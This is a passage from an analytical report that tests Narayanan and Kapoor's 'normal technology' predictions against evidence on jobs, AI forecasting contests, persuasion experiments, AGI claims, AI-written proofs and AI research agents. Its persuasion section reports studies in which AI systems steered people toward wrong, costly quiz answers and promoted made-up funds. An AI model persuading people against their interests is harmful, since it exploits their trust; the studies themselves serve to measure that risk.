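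A fall of 5.3% in less than three years is about 2% a year. At that pace, the industry would take about 35 years to halve, which is roughly the timescale Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But the decline may speed up, since it has only just begun and chatbots are much better now than when it started.

Narayanan's slides cite radiology as a reason not to infer job losses from what AI can do. The profession is projected to keep growing, although nobody has identified a capability that explains why AI hasn't replaced radiologists. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks that machines can take over one by one, which is how economists often treat it.

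HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and the economy had lost 6,000 jobs that month. There has been no sudden wave of layoffs, so the claim that AI would not cause mass displacement has held. The claim is less certain for young graduates looking for a first office job, because any harm to them would appear in hiring, where AI's effect is hardest to isolate.

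### Medicine, law and the roads

The guide to AI as Normal Technology argues that statistics about AI in risky professions are misleading because they mix trivial uses with dangerous ones. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but its count included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Asking for a second opinion is also safer than handing the decision to AI, since the doctor remains responsible and the AI may catch a mistake.

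The survey supports the prediction but is too old to settle it. Much better models have come out since 2024, and a chatbot that used to make obvious medical errors may now be worth consulting. Self-driving cars are stronger evidence for the prediction. Waymo, which grew out of Google, was testing them on public roads more than 15 years ago. Kapoor and colleagues now regard such cars as safer than human drivers and complain that people are still resisting them.

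Narayanan and Kapoor argue that malpractice liability, professional codes and regulation prevent widespread irresponsible use of AI in medicine. Lawyers have similar professional rules, yet many have filed briefs with AI-invented citations. A hospital needs permission to install an AI system, but a professional can use a chatbot on a phone without anyone's approval. The limited evidence suggests that the prediction has held for official deployment. The results for informal use are mixed.

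### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

The most common objection is that AI has already broken the historical pattern. Forty percent of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was an expensive purchase and a chatbot costs nothing to try. They add that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend using each one, and that counting those hours might even show that generative AI was adopted more slowly.

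They also criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than other services. The chart compares it with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Netflix, which launched as a paid service with a limited catalog. They say two months is too short for the hard parts of diffusion to begin.

They also reply that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people still have to work out how to use it. The distinction is sound, but deployment used to be slow too. In the 1990s, a family that wanted the internet had to wait until it could afford a computer and a connection, and more websites appeared while the family learned to use them. With AI, most of that wait is gone. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were wrong to dismiss people's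 sense of unusual speed as a cognitive bias at first. They now think instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels dramatically faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use each new capability.

"Slightly" may be too low. During the ten months at the software company, people learned to use the tools and changed how code review worked, which belong to the later, supposedly slow stages. But this shows only that fast change is possible in one favorable organization. The much smaller rise in software releases suggests that it hasn't yet happened across the industry.

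### Could AI remove its own bottlenecks?

Unlike a steam engine, AI can help redesign the work around it. The software company's human reviewers were a bottleneck, for example, so it brought in AI reviewers. By the formula above, if AI also doubled what people could accomplish in the rest of the work, a 180% increase in coding would raise the output of finished software by 127% instead of 24%.

This seriously challenges the comparison with electricity if the AI reviewers do the job as well as people. The flat rate of undone changes is encouraging, but He and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure software failures or code that becomes harder to maintain.

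Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many bottlenecks lie outside the work AI can do. They note that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay in modernizing it. They add that competition can cancel out the benefits. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more arguments, each has more to answer and neither may be better off. They made a similar argument about science in July 2025, comparing efforts to produce more research papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

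Drug development illustrates the limits of both positions. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that people who point this out often stop there, and should also ask how to make testing faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. The organization they founded that month studies such bottlenecks, and if it helps to remove them, AI will spread faster than the essay predicted. They would presumably welcome that, since they intended the essay as a recommendation as well as a prediction.

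### Is "normal" the wrong word?

Some critics think the word "normal" understates what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan foresees AI automating a broad range of human tasks and a growing share of whole occupations, which would be highly abnormal. Narayanan's slides compare the coming change in work to the Industrial Revolution. In this usage, a technology can redefine nearly every job and still be normal, so "normal" describes the speed of the effects and who controls them more than their eventual size.

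The education writer Audrey Watters makes the opposite complaint. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk from 23 November, Watters (2026) asks what changed between a book that called AI snake oil and an essay that called it normal. Watters doesn't accept that AI now works as advertised, and suggests that society may have grown used to false claims about it. Watters's main objection is that "normal" makes AI look like the latest step in inevitable progress. The talk draws on *Forces of Production*, a history of industrial automation in postwar America, in which David Noble argues that corporate and military interests shaped the technology while engineers presented their work as neutral. On this view, people should ask who benefits from a technology and whether they want it, instead of how fast it will spread.

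Watters acknowledges that this reading may be ungenerous, and in some respects it is. The harshest criticism in the book was of predictive AI, so the essay didn't have to reverse that criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. In their guide, they write that "normal" doesn't mean mundane, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. In one of his slides, Narayanan tells policymakers to worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence.

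Watters's point about power is still a useful correction to the four-stage model, which explains slow adoption mostly in terms of learning, safety and reorganization. The model leaves out people who understand a tool and choose not to use it. At Coinbase, engineers who made that choice lost their jobs. The same slides advise governments to promote diffusion, and Kapoor and colleagues say that protecting the status quo for its own sake impedes progress. They treat most resistance as an obstacle, whereas Watters thinks it may be the right decision.

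### What would count against the thesis?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made their core claim difficult to refute. They write in their guide that anyone who accepts their account of how technology affects society accepts the thesis, whatever AI's specific effects turn out to be. They add that human choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. They acknowledge that many readers find the thesis almost tautological, but defend stating it because believers in imminent superintelligence reject it. Those believers include serious people, so the thesis isn't empty.

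That is a reasonable defense of publishing the thesis, but it doesn't include a way to test it. The prediction that the transformation will take decades can be tested, because a fast transformation would contradict it. Narayanan and Kapoor have set no numerical thresholds for what counts as fast. The thresholds below are this report's proposal, with a deadline of the end of 2030, eight years after ChatGPT's release.

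| Measure | Recent level | What would count against the thesis by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American working hours that involve generative AI | 0.5% to 3.5% in August 2024 | More than 40% |
| Growth in American output per hour | About 2% a year in the long run | More than 3.5% a year on average from 2028 to 2030 |
| American white-collar employment | About 700,000 below April 2023 | At least 10% below April 2023, in a growing economy |
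| Global call-center employment | 5.3% below its 2023 peak | Less than half of its 2023 peak |
| Diagnosis in American hospitals | A doctor is responsible | AI diagnosing patients without a doctor's approval in most hospitals |

The first two thresholds are connected. If AI helped with 40% of working hours and still raised output in those hours by a quarter, productivity would be 10% higher, which over six years would add about 1.6 percentage points to annual growth. Heavy use alone would be weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, since they expect generative AI to become part of most knowledge work eventually. They would find it much harder to explain heavy use together with fast productivity growth. The economy must also be growing because an ordinary recession could destroy office jobs too.

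None of these thresholds looks close today, but four years is too short a time for that to show much. It is also too early to judge the main prediction. Their forecast that 2027 would look much like 2025 can be checked in about a year, though it already fits software development poorly.

Slow change by 2030 wouldn't by itself prove the critics right. If models stopped improving, their limited abilities could explain a lack of economic effects just as well as any bottleneck. The critics' thesis would gain the most support if AI kept getting much better while productivity growth stayed near 2%.

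## Can AI forecast and persuade better than trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also contains two predictions about AI's abilities, which are easier to refute than its thesis about the economy. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when those humans work in teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They set no deadline for either prediction.

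### Why they expected people to keep up

Computers beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like that. They argue that in many others, chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people already perform close to that limit. For example, a scandal that hasn't happened yet may decide an election, and even a more intelligent forecaster can't know about it.

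This is the irreducible error from their case against predictive AI, applied to world events instead of children's grades. But the new argument also has to assume that people are already close to the limit on accuracy. The existence of a limit doesn't show that, and as Narayanan had conceded, simple formulas often predict better than experts. More information can also shrink the irreducible error, as with the children's grades.

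The predictions also support their view of safety. They argue that if AI can't do meaningfully better than people using AI, keeping control of it becomes much easier, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". They admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting (being right only 80% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure) and limited patience in persuasion.

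### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a president an 80% chance of re-election scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the president wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the president loses. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

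If the true chance of the event is q, the average score works out as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error, and the rest is the forecaster's own error. If the president's true chance was 70%, a perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on average, and the forecaster who said 80% would score 0.22. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the average score, so it takes a lot of questions to tell a very good forecaster from a fairly good one.

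### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and often concern one-off events. Software generates the others from databases on subjects such as armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices.

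Six months after the essay, the superforecasters were ahead of the AI models, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* They still had a clear lead on questions from prediction platforms in the spring of 2026, with 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

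By July, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final forecast. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one on the leaderboard would occur by chance about 41% of the time. On the prediction-platform questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

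The comparison's weak point is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, has an interest in the answer, but its objection is correct.

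Superforecasters raised other objections in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many of the questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. The institute tests several systems every two weeks, so one will eventually do well by luck. Prediction platforms also publish their current odds, so an AI can start from the crowd's forecast and adjust it. These problems make ForecastBench a poor test of whether AI beats trained people at geopolitics, though they don't make the AI forecasts less accurate. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which should be much more informative.

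### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. Ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, make predictions that the bots can't see. Metaculus combines the ten forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common. The wider tournament covered politics, geopolitics, elections, business, science and sport. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

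In the table, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The scores come from Metaculus and, for the latest season, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
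| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction during the season in which the bots performed worst. A year later the gap had almost closed. The spring result has a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots may have been slightly better or somewhat worse. Wilson's figures for the summer imply a margin of error of about six points either way.

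Individual Pros still have an edge, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Combining bots into teams also helped, up to a point. The best bot in spring scored −4.5 by itself, but a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.1, presumably because the weak bots outweighed the strong ones.

People and AI systems compete against each other as individuals in the Metaculus Cup. An AI system came third in the spring of 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, as of 20 August, when the contest was still running. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he wrote that LLMs couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, but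 he has since changed his mind.

His explanation bears on the argument about limits, because a system that can find out more than a person needn't have better judgment to forecast better. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans to answer another. He says an LLM can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He also reports that the top human forecasters already use AI for research, so AI probably contributed to some of the "human" scores in open contests.

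### Is a tie the end of the race?

As worded, the forecasting prediction has held so far. None of these contests shows AI doing meaningfully better than a team of trained people, and Narayanan and Kapoor never said that AI wouldn't catch up. Their argument implies a tie, because if people are already near the limit of how accurately anyone can forecast, AI should improve until it matches them and then stop improving.

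An AI that is level with people could stay level or be about to overtake them. The next few seasons should show which. On the Metaculus scale, a confidence interval entirely above zero in two successive seasons would be good evidence that the prediction had failed, since the Pros met that standard when they were winning.

Whether the prediction has held up depends on how it is read. If "trained humans" means individual experts answering any kind of question, the results are mixed and moving against the prediction, because six of the ten Pros finished behind at least one bot in the summer. If it means a team working together with simple tools on geopolitical questions alone, none of these contests has tested the prediction. The Metaculus team's forecast is the median of ten separate forecasts, and geopolitics was only one of its subjects.

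Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. The claim that AI equals top humans is well supported, but the evidence that it beats them comes mostly from the Metaculus Cup. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at a harder kind of question, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash.

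Some evidence also suggests that people haven't reached the limit of forecasting accuracy in every area. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Bad luck wouldn't keep pushing forecasts in the same direction. The error isn't irreducible, because a forecaster could in principle learn to correct it.

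Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study forecasts about cause and effect. Unlike with an election, they can replay a game from the same point as often as they like and see the whole range of outcomes. That would also let them measure the irreducible error in the game directly and check how close people's forecasts get to it.

### Debating champions against a chatbot

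Research on persuasion looked inconclusive until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people. Results varied a lot with the model and the design of the conversation, and few of those studies could have used the models of 2026.

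The strongest test since then is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. The researchers tried hard to find people who could win:

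| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

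The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The most persuasive of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9.

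Champions did only slightly better than talented amateurs, and coaching hardly helped, but AI did much better than all of them. Without the AI results, the human figures would have looked like good evidence that people were near a limit. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a limit in forecasting because the best people get similar scores.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

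Narayanan and Kapoor had written that human limits on speed are irrelevant in most areas, but in text persuasion speed appears to have been decisive. They have a partial defense, because the platform blocked copying and pasting, and people couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A debater who could paste in prepared arguments would fairly count as a trained person with a simple tool, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may have slowed the humans.

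Most of the effect had also worn off five to ten months later, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot for that long, and difficulty reaching an audience already limits influence campaigns.

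### Getting people to act against their interests

The evidence above concerns opinions, but the prediction was about actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI talk to 14,779 people in Britain about real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, it raised the share who signed, with their real names and email addresses, by 19.7 percentage points. But how much a version of the AI changed opinions had almost no correlation with how many signatures it got. Packing a conversation with information was the best way to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. We therefore can't infer from AI's lead over debaters in changing opinions whether it would also lead at getting people to act.

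The petition study had no human persuaders, and signing a petition isn't against anyone's interest. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

The team that tested the debaters also compared AI with professionals at getting people to donate money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus, and so did the AI. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants got another £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

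This is a real cost, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already ruled out this kind of evidence. In their essay, they criticize an earlier study for asking people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. Giving away a pound is a small sacrifice, and someone who cares about children may not see it as a sacrifice at all.

A quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what the critics meant. Some of its 1,242 participants took a quiz and earned money for correct answers. Others earned money for persuading the quiz takers to choose a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended it and 35.4% when a person did, a difference of 10.3 points (95% interval 5.9 to 14.8).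 Each question had only two options, so some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, but that applies equally to both groups.

Following the bad advice cost the quiz takers money, so they did act against their interests, though unknowingly, like most people who fall for a scam. The human persuaders, however, were ordinary online workers with a cash incentive and no training. Claude's influence also weakened over the ten questions, while theirs didn't.

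*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes a task with a more realistic temptation. Participants, who believe they are testing an investment platform, can keep a small bonus or invest it in made-up funds that the AI promotes. But the comparison group reads flip cards instead of talking to a salesperson, so the experiment can't show whether AI does better than trained people.

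The prediction about persuasion remains untested as worded. One study included trained professionals and another included action against self-interest, but none of these studies included both. Of the four verdicts, "not yet due" fits best, though the evidence so far is unfavorable to Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI won both contests and the model in the quiz was already old by 2026.

On a looser reading, which counts any action that requires a sacrifice, the prediction has failed, because AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers. A stricter reading counts only actions that seriously harm the people who take them, such as handing over their savings, when they have good reason to refuse. Researchers can't ethically run that experiment, so the evidence would have to come from real frauds, in which victims aren't randomly assigned to a human or an AI.

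## Were they right about AGI and self-improving AI?

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, and some commentators declared that AGI had arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in May with the essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argued that if AGI were as momentous as people expected, nobody would need to debate whether it existed, just as the first atomic bomb test left no room for debate. They also argued that a company's announcement of AGI would change very little the next day, because other businesses would still have to build products around it and reorganize their work.

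The claim has held so far, though it has been only partly tested. In 2026, AI reached human level on the hardest ARC-AGI puzzles and helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but neither caused a visible jump in economic output.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published a month earlier, had called superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. That conception puts every mind on a single scale, with mice near the bottom, Einstein much higher and AI soon far above both. They thought what mattered was power, or the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get most of their power from knowledge and tools. People today have much the same brains as people did before farming, but can now change the climate. They therefore thought AI should be compared with a person who has tools, including other AI.

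This is a better argument against the single scale than against superintelligence. In the Asterisk essay of November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves signed a definition of "strong AGI" that doesn't require a scale. The definition covers systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Replacing "top humans" with "top humans using the best tools" gives a coherent definition of superintelligence, whether or not it can be built.

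They expect gradual progress mainly because AI has to learn from its failures at real tasks. Developers must wait for that data, and people may not want to be experimented on in the meantime. In a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Narayanan), Narayanan named some results that would count against this view. One was a system that learned from games and then did well at open-ended tasks. The most convincing would be a real-world skill that a company developed mostly in the lab, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

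### When would the view have failed?

The Asterisk essay also contains their clearest failure condition. If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, by late 2035, they accept that "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". They don't expect this to happen, because they think strong AGI depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design and so can't be reached just by making LLMs larger in a lab. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

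Their co-authors from *AI 2027* disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. By those forecasts, the normal-technology view has roughly an even chance or worse of passing its own test, depending on how soon deployment follows development.

This condition is much more testable than the economic thesis, which almost nothing could refute. But it has a large gap, because the essay leaves unclear whether a company that built strong AGI and used it only for its own research would count as having deployed it.

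### Does a proof count as new science?

The essay also makes a nearer-term forecast that in early 2029 people will still do most jobs and AI will "not be able to independently discover new science". The prediction about science looked doubtful within about a year.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities that look almost identical. For a table of four numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, they are

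determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, taught to students, that finds it in fewer than 10,000 operations. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires must eventually outgrow any fixed power of the table's size.

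A day later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two tables of n rows and n columns by the school method takes about n³ multiplications, or a trillion when n is 10,000. An exponent of 9/4 reduces that to about a billion, apart from a constant factor that may be large. OpenAI had published the faster method in October. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (November 2026), the November paper added the proof that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI did more than prove a result that everyone had guessed.

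A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, also appeared in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out.

People contributed a lot to these results. They posed all three problems, developed the theory around them over decades, trained the models, and wrote Lean, the software that checks proofs line by line. Outside researchers have since re-proved the faster multiplication method. Lean can confirm that a proof is right but not how much help the AI had, so the AI's independence is harder to establish than the correctness of its answers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the three results but the weakest evidence of independence, because people could have done much of the work on a proof produced "with AI".

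Mathematics should count as science in judging the forecast, although a defender could object that it involves no experiments. The essay made no exception for mathematics, and VP ≠ VNP is a central result in theoretical computer science. AI should also get full credit for solving a problem it didn't choose, as a person would for solving one from 1859, although a defender could object that an independent scientist chooses the question.

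The forecast's date is more than two years away, but models are unlikely to lose these abilities by then, so one clear case is enough to refute it early. The forecast has already failed for mathematics, but it can't yet be judged for sciences that depend on experiments. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen made the same mistake, so skepticism about AI alone can't explain it.

### Six days to write a research paper

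A proof is unusually easy to check. Most research isn't, and Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues think this difference explains where AI has improved most. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no automatic answer key, using what they call a shadow evaluation:

1. They found the authors of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. The authors wrote down one research question from each paper without hinting at promising approaches.
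2. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web.
3. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It could ask several AI reviewers for comments along the way.
4. The original authors graded the result as if they were reviewing for a conference.

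One question was about describing and controlling the personas a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has received data unlike what it was built for.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
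| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with. The agents did less well when an idea failed. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

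AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as human reviewers did. Over about fifteen rounds, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They never started over, although each had more than half of its model budget left. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread.

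Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. Experts who rightly doubted the agents' judgment had still underestimated their engineering ability.

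Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them and had their own approaches to defend. NeurIPS reviews are also unreliable. When the conference ran its process twice on the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far below the borderline, and the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the papers. A more serious limitation is that nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the experiment shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper but not whether a person could have done better in that time.

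The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw most of the same failures. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, though it did find realistic data. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced how they chose the questions and read the logs.

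### Is the gap growing?

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results software can check, and open-ended tasks, whose quality humans must judge. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every attempt. Software can score a million programs overnight, while an expert might need days to grade one research paper.

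METR tested both kinds of task in its latest study of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the estimates with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week, and horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow about tenfold a year.

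The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the differences between people, could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

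The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

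Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion, but less clearly. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Programmers can test inference code, so a lack of checkable results can't fully explain those failures. Difficulty and unfamiliar context must explain some of the unevenness.

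*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data with task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since Naam didn't compare the companies' figures with direct METR measurements of the same models, but a gap that large is hard to explain by extrapolation alone.

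All of this is good evidence for a gap, but the evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Showing growth takes at least two measurements of open-ended work, and the shadow evaluations so far give only one generation of results. Pilot runs of the same model without reasoning produced much worse writing and literature reviews, so more reasoning evidently helps with open-ended work too. Scores on Epoch's own staff tasks, which people graded, have also risen from zero to about 65%.

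The best way to show that the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is closing would be to compare models' success on tasks that take people equally long. Suppose that, among tasks that take a person a week, models now complete half of the verifiable ones and none of the open-ended ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. If the figures a year later were 90% and 60%, the gap would have shrunk to 30 points. Graders should also receive a mix of human and AI research papers without knowing which is which. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with better models, which will provide at least part of this comparison.

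The gap could close quickly if AI learned to grade open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the grades that reinforcement learning needs. Their AI reviewers looked promising because they kept rejecting the two bad papers they were given, but with no good papers in the test, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Someone could fairly easily check whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad by giving them a mix of strong and weak papers that experts have already graded.

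### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

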